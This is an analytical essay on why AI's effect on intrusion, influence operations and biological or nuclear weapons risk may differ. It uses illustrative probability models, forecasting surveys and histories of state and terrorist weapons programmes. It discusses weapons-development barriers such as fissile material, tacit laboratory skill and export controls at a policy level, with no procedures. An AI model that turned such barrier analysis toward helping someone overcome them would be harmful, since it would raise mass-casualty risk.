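# Physical bottlenecks and purely digital channels in AI-enabled threats

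## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence can help people do several kinds of deliberate harm, including breaking into computer systems, spreading propaganda and making biological weapons. A common argument in AI policy holds that these dangers grow at different rates as AI models improve, because some of the harms need physical work and others need almost none. Suppose two people gain access to a better model on the same night. The first wants to break into company networks, and by the next day the new model can attempt more intrusions than the old one did, on the same computers and without anyone learning new skills. The second wants to make a dangerous virus and now has a better plan for the laboratory work, but still needs a laboratory, supplies and weeks of practice.

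Carter Musheno (2026) sets out the public version of the argument in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Musheno writes that as models become more intelligent, they become more dangerous at different rates in different domains. The danger grows fastest in intrusion, because whole operations happen online and because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. It grows more slowly in biology and nuclear weapons, because a model supplies neither the materials nor the facilities.

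### Terms

General capability is the broad ability of AI models across reasoning, coding, knowledge and long tasks. Researchers don't measure it directly but infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale that gives models higher scores for doing well on harder benchmarks.

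A threat channel is a route by which someone could cause harm. Examples include biological attacks, computer intrusions and influence operations, which are organised and often covert attempts to shift what a public believes. Each channel consists of steps. A digital step can be done entirely by a person or a model reading, writing, reasoning or running software. A physical step needs hands, materials, equipment or presence at a place. Many channels include both kinds. For example, someone planning a biological attack would read papers, which is a digital step, and would also have to do physical work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or machines handle real biological or chemical material.

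Some obstacles don't fit clearly into either category. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the danger thresholds that AI companies have published. It sorts the barriers to a biological attack into informational, physical and institutional ones, and adds tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually gain by practice or from one another. Tacit knowledge belongs mostly with the physical obstacles, though experts dispute how much of it a model can put into words.

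Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than the same person would do using only other resources, usually the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as comparisons of this kind. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for AI's ability to do research tasks faster and with less human expertise. In this looser sense, a gain would count as uplift even if a search engine would have helped just as much.

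How much uplift a person gets from AI depends on what they already have. Musheno describes an actor on a ladder below a gate, with some rungs already in place (money, expertise, materials, access). AI adds some of the missing rungs but not others. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while an organised group can turn the same information into working capacity by pooling skills and equipment. States may gain least relative to what they can already do, though a small gain for a state could matter more in absolute terms.

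Coupling is how much the risk in a whole threat channel changes when general capability changes, whereas uplift concerns particular people and tasks. A model could double a beginner's score on a written planning exercise and still leave the channel's coupling near zero if the beginner fails at the laboratory bench exactly as before.

### The argument step by step

1. General capability raises performance on many cognitive tasks at once.
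2. Causing harm requires a series of steps to succeed.
3. Some threat channels contain physical steps, and better reasoning does not supply what those steps need.
4. Computer intrusion and influence operations contain few physical steps.
5. So the risk in channels with physical steps follows general capability loosely, and the risk of intrusion and influence operations follows it closely.

The statistical evidence for premise 1 is good. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. Between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it is still 0.68. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables behind a set of scores, to the results of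 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

Part of this agreement arises because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, as Epoch AI warns. A benchmark with a long history of results therefore tends to show higher correlations than one with only recent models. Analysts also disagree about how many factors there are, and the count depends as much on the analyst's rule for keeping a factor as on the data. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reviews several attempts: Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 models on twelve tests, an analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks produced three factors, and Maimon and colleagues extracted eight from 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

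It is harder to say what the common factor consists of. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all by investing in each one separately because customers want them all. The essay's evidence slightly favours the second. Removing the general dimension leaves a smaller one on which Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 stand out. These models were strong at tasks that require acting on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which is roughly what one would expect from where the company had put its effort.

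Premise 1 is only the claim that scores rise together, so it holds in either world, but the difference matters later in the argument. In the contingent world, a developer could improve a model's programming without paying to improve its virology. If the skills that are easy to check get most of the investment, as Musheno suggests, models would become better at intrusion than at biological attack even if neither involved any physical steps. Some of the gap that people attribute to laboratory work may therefore come from how developers spend their training budgets.

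Premise 2 is close to a truism, and risk modellers build it into their equations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk into the number of actors, how often they launch attacks, the probability that the set of steps succeeds, and the harm if it does. The premise matters because strength at one step does not make up for failure at another. An attacker who does nine steps well but cannot do the tenth causes no harm by that route, so help with the nine is worth little until the tenth becomes possible. Anterola and colleagues qualify this by adding that where several routes lead past the same obstacle, the chance of getting past it is at least as high as on the best single route, so an analyst who assumes there is only one route will understate the risk.

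The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Lalitha Sundaram, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, calls the transition to the physical world "a significant pinch point" because a design needs repeated testing on real material. She cites a March 2025 report in which the US National Academies concluded that AI-enabled biological tools, however advanced, do not necessarily lower the barriers between a digital design and a physical product. Chan and colleagues reached a similar view in September 2026, finding that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks.

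The premise allows that a model can help a good deal. A model can explain why an experiment failed, which may save someone a month, but it cannot supply the material, equipment or practical skill. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded than Sundaram about this constraint, and write that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers hold back people who want such weapons. Laboratory automation could also turn some physical steps into digital ones, so Anterola and colleagues treat the premise as a time-limited assumption that needs monitoring.

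Premise 4 is more likely to hold for cyberattacks than for influence operations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with cyberattacks, which can be entirely digital and in theory need no human involvement. Influence operations require little more physical labor or material than cyberattacks, but they do need an audience. Musheno points out that generating propaganda with AI does not supply people who trust its source, and Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

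This exposes a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Influence operations need an audience, which is not a physical step but which better reasoning does not supply. Line 5 therefore depends on an unstated assumption that physical steps are the main constraint on any channel. That could be false for influence operations, in which case all four premises would be true and the risk would still follow capability only loosely. Intrusion has a milder version of the same problem, because the harm from a successful attack depends heavily on the target, so twice as many break-ins need not cause twice the damage.

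### Low, weakly coupled, independent

Three claims about a risk are easily confused: that it is low, that it responds weakly to general capability, and that it changes independently of other risks. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated a baseline chance of 0.15% a year that one person or a group of up to five causes an epidemic by engineering a virus. Because an epidemic could kill millions, the expected toll, averaged over years with and without one, was about 2,000 deaths a year. Righetti then supposed that AI systems had made an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering able to synthesise a dangerous virus, and could also help them draw up a workable plan of attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly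 chance rose to about 1% and the expected toll to 14,000 deaths a year.

So a low risk can still respond strongly, in this case by a factor of about seven. The figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the second probability runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimate also assumes that many more graduates can do the laboratory work. It doesn't cover whether a better model would make them able to, which is the link that is weak according to premise 3. Someone could therefore accept every figure in Righetti's report and still think that biological risk is loosely coupled to general capability.

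Formal risk modelling separates the level of a risk from how much AI changes it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate the uplift from AI.

A rare catastrophe can be weakly coupled to AI capability and still be the risk most worth preventing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one channel has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing two million people, while another kills 50 people every year. Their expected annual deaths are 2,000 and 50. If a new generation of models raises the first figure by 10% and doubles the second, the second channel has responded ten times as strongly in proportion, but the first has added 200 expected deaths a year and the second only 50.

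Independence depends on correlation, meaning how closely the risks in two channels rise and fall together. A weakly coupled channel can still be strongly correlated with the rest. If general capability were the only thing that affected either risk, a channel whose risk rose by 1% with each new model and one whose risk rose by 50% would still rise at the same moments, and their correlation would be close to perfect. Decorrelation, the weakening of this joint movement, requires other forces that affect the slow channel much more than capability does, such as the supply of trained people and controls on materials. Some outside forces instead increase correlation. For example, a war could increase the number of people attempting both kinds of attack, which would raise both risks together for reasons unrelated to AI.

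### Why the answer matters

Defenders plan as if emergencies will mostly arrive one at a time. If a single cause increases every threat at once, a government could face more intrusions, propaganda and attempted biological attacks in the same few years, with one budget and one pool of experts to deal with them all. Defences that would have coped with any one of these increases may then be overwhelmed.

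*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts in repeated rounds, groups cyber operations, bioengineering and strategic manipulation together as dangerous capabilities with low probability and high impact. It adds that AI development is outpacing oversight and that containing such capabilities becomes infeasible once they spread. If the argument in the five lines above is sound, these dangers will arrive at different speeds, and physical steps will delay threats in one channel while defenders deal with another. Anyone who relies on that delay will prepare in the wrong order if the argument is unsound.

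Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Scholars of past weapons programmes, such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, stress hands-on skill and organisation as the barriers that matter. Biosecurity researchers such as Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments overrate those barriers. Harvard's Belfer Center regards the lowering of barriers as the most immediate misuse risk.

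## A model of how AI capability becomes risk

How much physical steps limit a risk depends on how many there are, how hard they are, and what attackers do after failing. A small mathematical model helps separate these factors. Its worked examples use illustrative numbers, not measured ones, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

### Success as a product of steps

Suppose an attack takes four steps, all four must succeed, and success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the four probabilities:

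P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

In an illustrative model, two threat channels each have four steps, and each step has a 0.3 chance of success. An attack through either channel succeeds with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. A better AI model then raises the chance of success to 0.6 for every digital step. This improves all four steps in the first channel, which is entirely digital, but only two in the second, where the other two steps are physical and stay at 0.3.

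| Illustrative channel | Before | After | Increase | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digital steps | 0.0081 | 0.1296 | 16-fold | 1 |
| Two digital, two physical | 0.0081 | 0.0324 | 4-fold | 0.09 |

The chance of success in the second channel has a ceiling because even an attacker with perfect digital help must complete two physical steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.3. But the ceiling is 11 times the starting chance, so a channel with physical steps can still become much more dangerous.

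Making the physical steps harder lowers the risk but does not weaken its coupling to AI capability. If each of the two physical steps had an illustrative success chance of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the attack would be a hundred times less likely to succeed, but doubling the chance of success at each of the two digital steps would still multiply the attack's chances by four. Coupling is weak when AI helps with few of the steps, or when the steps it helps with have little room to improve. Perfect digital help would raise the overall chance of success by less than a quarter for an expert who already completes each digital step with probability 0.9, but by far more for a beginner.

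### Why digital steps respond faster

An attacker can copy software and run many attempts at once, and loses little when one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.3, for illustration, ten attempts give a 97% chance and two give 51%. A better AI model raises p for both digital and physical attacks, but only a digital attacker can also raise n easily, because each physical attempt uses up material and takes days or weeks.

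An unreliable AI model is also more useful when failed attempts are easy to retry. In early 2025, Epoch AI noted that a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. The best model at the time could do software tasks that take a human expert about an hour, but only 50% of the time. At 80% reliability the figure was about 15 minutes, and a rough extrapolation to 99% gave less than a minute. Models now manage far longer tasks, but the same trade-off still matters when comparing digital and physical channels. Someone who can check the result in seconds and try again can work at the 50% horizon, while someone about to commit a month's work and most of their supplies to one plan needs much more reliable advice, so the same model is in effect less capable for them.

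Fast feedback helps in two ways. An error message lets an AI agent correct a program at once, whereas an experiment may fail after two weeks for any of a dozen reasons. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks that a computer can grade, and Musheno cites this as one reason models' intrusion skills have grown quickly.

The distinction between digital and physical is therefore partly a proxy for how much an attempt costs and how long it takes. The proxy is imperfect because some physical tasks are quick and cheap, and because a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, so the attacker cannot retry freely.

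### What the simple version leaves out

An attacker who is good at one step tends to be good at the others, so the steps are not independent in practice. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that half of all attackers have a 0.5 chance of success at every step and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is still 0.3, but the average chance of completing all four is 0.0313, almost all of it from the skilled half. That is nearly four times the 0.0081 we would get by multiplying the averages.

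If a new model raises the unskilled half's chance of success to 0.5 on two digital steps but leaves it at 0.1 on two physical ones, the average chance of completing all four rises only from 0.0313 to 0.0325. If all four steps were digital and rose to 0.5, the average would double. On these assumptions, physical steps limit risk much more than the first example suggested.

Attackers also retry, and if they could repeat the physical steps indefinitely, the ceiling of 0.09 would disappear. Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey to estimate how long people would persist, with data on diets and gym membership as a rough check. He estimated that of those willing to spend at least a month trying to make a biological weapon, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Many would stop, plausibly because easier kinds of attack exist. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI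 system would have to help the people who give up after three to six months as well as the few who persist.

Attackers who do not give up may change their route. Suppose a second route to the same harm has three digital steps, each with an illustrative 0.1 chance of success, and one physical step with a 0.3 chance. The whole route has a 0.0003 chance of success, so attackers ignore it. If a better model raises each digital step to 0.6, the route's chance becomes 0.0648, twice that of the improved four-step route in the table. An analyst who tracked only the old route would report a fourfold increase in the chance of success, although the attacker's best available chance had risen eightfold.

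The number of attackers matters too. If 100 people each attempt an attack with a 0.0081 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. Raising each person's chance to 0.0324 increases this to 96%, and raising it to 0.1296 increases it to almost 100%. On this measure, the large difference between the two channels nearly vanishes, but it remains for engineered epidemics because so few people attempt them. Righetti put the chance of such an attack by an individual or very small group at about 1% a year, before considering whether the disease would spread. With so few attempts, the risk stays roughly proportional to each attacker's chance of success.

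Finally, AI capability may replace some of the physical work. A better plan can reduce the number of experiments a person needs, and good coaching can help them do those experiments better. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the two physical steps from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of success in the mixed channel would rise sevenfold instead of fourfold. The argument for weak coupling therefore holds only if AI barely affects the physical steps, and the evidence on that comes from laboratory trials.

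### Weak links in economics and biology

Economists use similar models for production. One is Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The Scaffold's *The work that remains* summarises its core idea as output being the product of the qualities of all the components. An attacker's chance of success is likewise the product of the chances of success at each step.

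*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to AI. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive because they still have to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

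In the step model, perfecting half of the steps multiplied success by 11. This contrasts with Jones's weak-link economy partly because steps that start with a 0.3 chance of success have a lot of room to improve. The two models also combine tasks differently. The step model multiplies the steps together, so a gain at any step multiplies the total, while in a weak-link economy an abundance of one input adds little if another is scarce. If an attack works more like Jones's economy, so that a shortage of bench skill makes extra planning almost useless, the step model overstates how much digital help can do.

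Which steps are weak links can also change. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. It argues that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Automating a physical step in an attack would likewise turn a step that hardly responds to progress into one that does.

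Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits. Building something requires every link to hold, but breaking one link is enough to sabotage it. Someone who hacks the financial system exploits other people's weak links, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon must first complete a chain of their own. This is a second reason to expect AI to affect intrusion more strongly than biological weapons development, and it would apply even if both kinds of attack were entirely digital.

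Sandberg and Nelson developed a chain model of biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They gave each actor a level of power, roughly its skill and resources, and assumed that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, the most likely perpetrator of a biological attack is still a powerful actor. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

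An illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of success at each step, and ten powerful actors each have a 0.8 chance. If an attack takes four steps, the expected number of successes is one for the weak group and about four for the powerful group. If it takes two steps, the expected numbers are 100 and about six. An AI model that guaranteed everyone success at two digital steps would in effect reduce four steps to two, which would increase the total number of successes and make weak actors responsible for most of them. Helping unskilled attackers with digital steps made almost no difference in the earlier case, but they were only half of all attackers there, and here they outnumber the powerful by a thousand to one. The strength of coupling therefore depends heavily on how many weak actors want to attempt an attack, which is among the least known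 quantities in the subject.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on every actor. Montague (2023) builds on this point in a reply, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, arguing that one step towards a new agent of very high consequence is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it, and that AI does not ease it because the work is limited by real-world data, not reasoning. If so, only well-resourced programmes could succeed, and the large number of weak actors would hardly matter. This conclusion depends on the size of the gap, which is Montague's judgement in a theoretical paper that starts from the lack of empirical data. The argument also covers only novel agents of global consequence, not smaller attacks.

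### When two risks move together

A second piece of arithmetic shows how coupling and outside forces together determine the correlation between two risks. Write the risk in channel j as Rⱼ, and let

log Rⱼ = aⱼ + λⱼg + eⱼ

Here aⱼ sets the channel's baseline risk, g is general capability, λⱼ is the coupling, and eⱼ covers all other factors, such as policing, the supply of trained people and the number of would-be attackers. Logarithms turn the product of steps into a sum, so a channel's coupling is the sum of its steps' responses to capability. On this scale, the 16-fold increase in the first example is therefore twice as large as the fourfold one. A constant λⱼ is only an approximation, because a step that is already near certainty no longer responds to capability.

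Suppose that g, e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to one another, with variances σ_g², σ₁² and σ₂². The two risks then share only g, so their covariance is λ₁λ₂σ_g². The variance of each log risk is λⱼ²σ_g² + σⱼ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ = λ₁λ₂σ_g² ÷ √[(λ₁²σ_g² + σ₁²)(λ₂²σ_g² + σ₂²)]

If all three variances have an illustrative value of 1 and both couplings are 2, the correlation is 0.8. If the second coupling falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.4. People have this result in mind when they argue that physical steps will keep biological risk separate from the other risks.

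If the coupling stays at 0.5 but the standard deviation of e₂ falls from 1 to 0.1, little besides AI affects the second risk. The correlation rises to about 0.88, higher than when both channels were strongly coupled, because the second risk changes only slightly but nearly always when the first does. Physical steps therefore make two risks less correlated only if they also expose one of them to strong influences that don't affect the other.

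Fast progress in AI makes the two risks move together more. When all the other values are those that gave a correlation of 0.4, letting general capability vary three times as much raises the correlation to 0.82, although neither coupling has changed. A government that sees the two risks move separately in a year when AI changes little should not assume they will do so over a decade when it changes a great deal.

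The other forces may also be correlated with one another. If the correlation between e₁ and e₂ is 0.5, as it might be during a war, the figure of 0.4 becomes 0.6. If it is −0.5, perhaps because attackers abandon one method when the other becomes easier, the figure falls to 0.2. Nobody has good data on either effect.

### Whether capability is a single quantity

The formula treats general capability as one number, g. The high correlations between benchmarks support this, but estimates of how much a single factor explains vary widely. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that one weighted combination of benchmark scores accounted for about half of the variance among models, the most that any such combination could. The large weights were all positive and similar in size, as expected if the combination reflects a general capability. Another combination, on which Claude models stand out, explained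 less of the variance and was on the edge of statistical significance. The remaining combinations were consistent with noise.

Newer work suggests the common factor may be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On five well-known benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variance among the 19 models with complete results, compared with the usual 40–60% in human cognitive tests. Krakauer then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks. The component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next group, and to 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to separate tests that reward a long search for an answer from tests that reward broad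 recall.

Krakauer acknowledges that the last of these periods contains just four models, too few to confirm a second factor. The wide spread of release dates also inflates the 90%, just as a wider range of g raised the correlation between two risks. The much larger sample in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* showed no sign of a second factor, and all ten of its benchmarks correlated strongly with the first.

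Another 2026 analysis, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, extends Epoch AI's single scale to four axes of skill. One reason was that some benchmarks are hard for models but trivial for people, so no single order of difficulty fits both. Because an attacker combines human and machine abilities, a model's score on a common scale may be a poor guide to how much it would help a particular person.

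If there are two or more factors, the formula needs another term for each, and two channels could diverge because they draw on different skills. Most of the evidence suggests that such differences are still small compared with the general trend. However, all of these benchmarks run on computers, so a factor extracted from them shows that digital abilities rise together but not whether anyone's laboratory work improves with them.

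### Two attempts to measure biological coupling

Righetti's GovAI model is a chain of six factors: the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also overcome obstacles outside it, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. In his scenario for AI coaching, the number of capable people rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and an epidemic becomes about seven times as likely.

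The difference comes from who the newly capable people are. Righetti assumes that science and engineering graduates are now about a tenth as likely to attempt an attack as people with doctorates in laboratory biology. He doubles the graduates' rate in the AI scenario, reasoning that more of them would try if they were likelier to succeed, but each newly capable graduate still adds less risk than a specialist.

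When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year because the other factors limited them. When he raised only the share of graduates who would try, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. A test of an AI model's laboratory advice measures the change in laboratory success but not the change in the share of graduates who would try.

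The six subject experts who reviewed the model expected a smaller effect from the same scenario. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. If risk rose in proportion to the number of capable people, it would scale with that number to the power of 1. Righetti's estimates imply a power of about 0.8, and the experts' about 0.7. Either would be a fairly strong link between the two, but the scenario assumes the number of capable people.

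The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered the whole path from AI capability to harm. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of experts on a written virology troubleshooting test in early 2026.

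Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the condition was met, so the experts' forecast for 2028 should have become 1.5%.

Later forecasts did not show the same jump. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people after o3's result, in connection with a trial of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The respondents' median for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage. It fell to 0.2% when they learned that the trial had found no significant benefit. The comparison between the surveys is loose because the second group had a larger share of professional-style forecasters and fewer biologists. Still, the fivefold jump in the first survey now looks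 more like a guess about what a world with such an AI would be like than an estimate of how much the test result itself adds to the risk. Both surveys may also combine attacks with accidents. Parry and colleagues state that their definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory leaks, so AI help for attackers accounts for less of the total.

Parry and colleagues' survey also provides a more direct estimate. They asked participants to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of beginners with AI succeeded, against 5% without it. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so risk slightly more than doubled for a fivefold gain in skill, a power of about 0.5. Participants expected the success rate of beginners with AI to rise from the trial's 5% to 11% by 2030. Together, these figures imply that five years of progress in AI would raise the risk by about half, which is weak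 coupling. The forecast of progress is the least reliable part of this estimate, since most of the earlier panel had been wrong by at least five years about when AI would match the virologists.

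## Skill, materials and access in weapons programmes

The forecasts of weak coupling assume that many people with a good plan from an AI model would still fail at the physical work. Records of attempts by governments and terrorist groups to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons before language models existed show that they struggled to get materials, learn to use them, and find people and premises without attracting attention. AI might teach someone to overcome one of these barriers, do the work for them, or only help them plan around it.

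### Materials

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design an atomic bomb using only published sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after a worry in Washington about which country would build a bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, describes the experiment. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reactions would give away a secret. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The work took three years instead of the one their managers had expected. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, then told them that their bomb would have exploded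 with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The main expense was producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, and the design cost little by comparison. The project's report estimated that a country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million at the prices of the time, and then about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI model that could produce the same design in an afternoon would save a few physicists three years of work, but it would not reduce the cost of the reactor.

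The experiment is weaker evidence that anyone with a library can learn to make a bomb. Frank doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. Nobody built their design. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University scholar cites research in which American weapons scientists estimated that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years.

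Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a country can buy equipment without being able to use it. Libya and Iraq both bought centrifuge technology for enriching uranium, but it stayed in its delivery crates because neither country had people who could operate it or make the missing parts.

She argues that analysts were wrong to apply the nuclear pattern to biology. The equipment and supplies for a biological programme are sold commercially because they have ordinary uses in medicine and industry. The work is hard because living organisms respond to handling and to their surroundings, and experience with one organism carries over poorly to another. In her account, a nuclear programme faces both material and knowledge barriers, while a biological programme faces mainly a knowledge barrier, but a more difficult one.

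Materials still matter in biology, partly because shortages demand extra skill. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that export controls force secret programmes to buy from many different suppliers. The parts may not work together, so staff have to do further research, which exposes gaps in what they know. If AI helped with that research, it would weaken the controls without supplying materials.

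Chemical weapons fall in between. Chemicals are more stable and predictable than organisms, so controls on ingredients do more to prevent people from making weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare plants that handle certain toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, and to open those plants to inspectors. Designs are plentiful. Researchers at a drug-design company once had their AI tool look for toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it proposed tens of thousands. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded that the researchers had made none of them and did not know whether anyone could. Sundaram adds that plenty of toxic substances are already well known and that the tool did not address stability.

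AI cannot replace fissile material or teach anyone to build a nuclear weapon without it. At most, it can help people plan around shortages. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a series based on interviews with laboratory scientists, lists purchasing and logistics among the tasks AI could make easier. For groups without a state's resources, nuclear risk should therefore depend hardly at all on AI capability. In biology, where the materials are easier to get, how much AI capability affects risk depends much more on skill.

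### Skill

The idea of tacit knowledge predates the debate about weapons. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it to explain how buyers and sellers act on local understanding, and to Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists rely on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak describe three kinds: expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been, bodily skill, and know-how that belongs to a team.

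One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples from physics involves both judgement and bodily skill. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists suspected them of making up the figures. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a former Soviet scientist showed a British laboratory how they had done it. They hung the sapphire from a greased thread, and the trick was to use oil from human skin instead of animal grease. Although this could be written down in a sentence, the British physicists needed about a year of practice to match the results, and they persisted because they had seen it work.

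Team knowledge was especially hard to transfer in the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* recounts how an institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years. The plant took five years to achieve production, and its weapon still differed from the original.

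In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new centre with leading virologists. They still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Starting with no earlier programme to learn from could take even longer. Veterans of the American programme, which began that way, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

These delays did not stop the Soviet Union from making biological weapons in very large quantities. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, cite a figure of hundreds of tons for one agent. The Soviet record shows that a large organisation needs years to build the skill for a military arsenal. It is weaker evidence about whether a smaller, cruder attack would need as much.

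Some of the evidence comes from people's memories and opinions. A former Soviet weapons scientist first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could easily make a particular weapon. After she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he concluded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. The second answers were better informed, but asking people to go through each stage also encourages them to list obstacles.

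Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had far more money than most terrorist groups. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, estimates its wealth at $1 billion and lists doctors, engineers and microbiologists among its specialists. When members sprayed what they believed was a deadly agent from a Tokyo rooftop, they harmed nobody. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, however, describes the team as lacking expertise in biology, with a leader who knew something about a different area of the field.

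Both accounts agree that the cult lacked experience with the particular work, but their implications for AI differ. If trained microbiologists failed, then an AI model that raised a beginner to the level of a general microbiologist would not be enough. If the team had little training, its failure shows only that people without expertise fail when they have no advice, which a model can offer. One reader of Olvera's essay, who reported having worked with similar biological materials, attributed the cult's failure to freakish incompetence that another group might not repeat.

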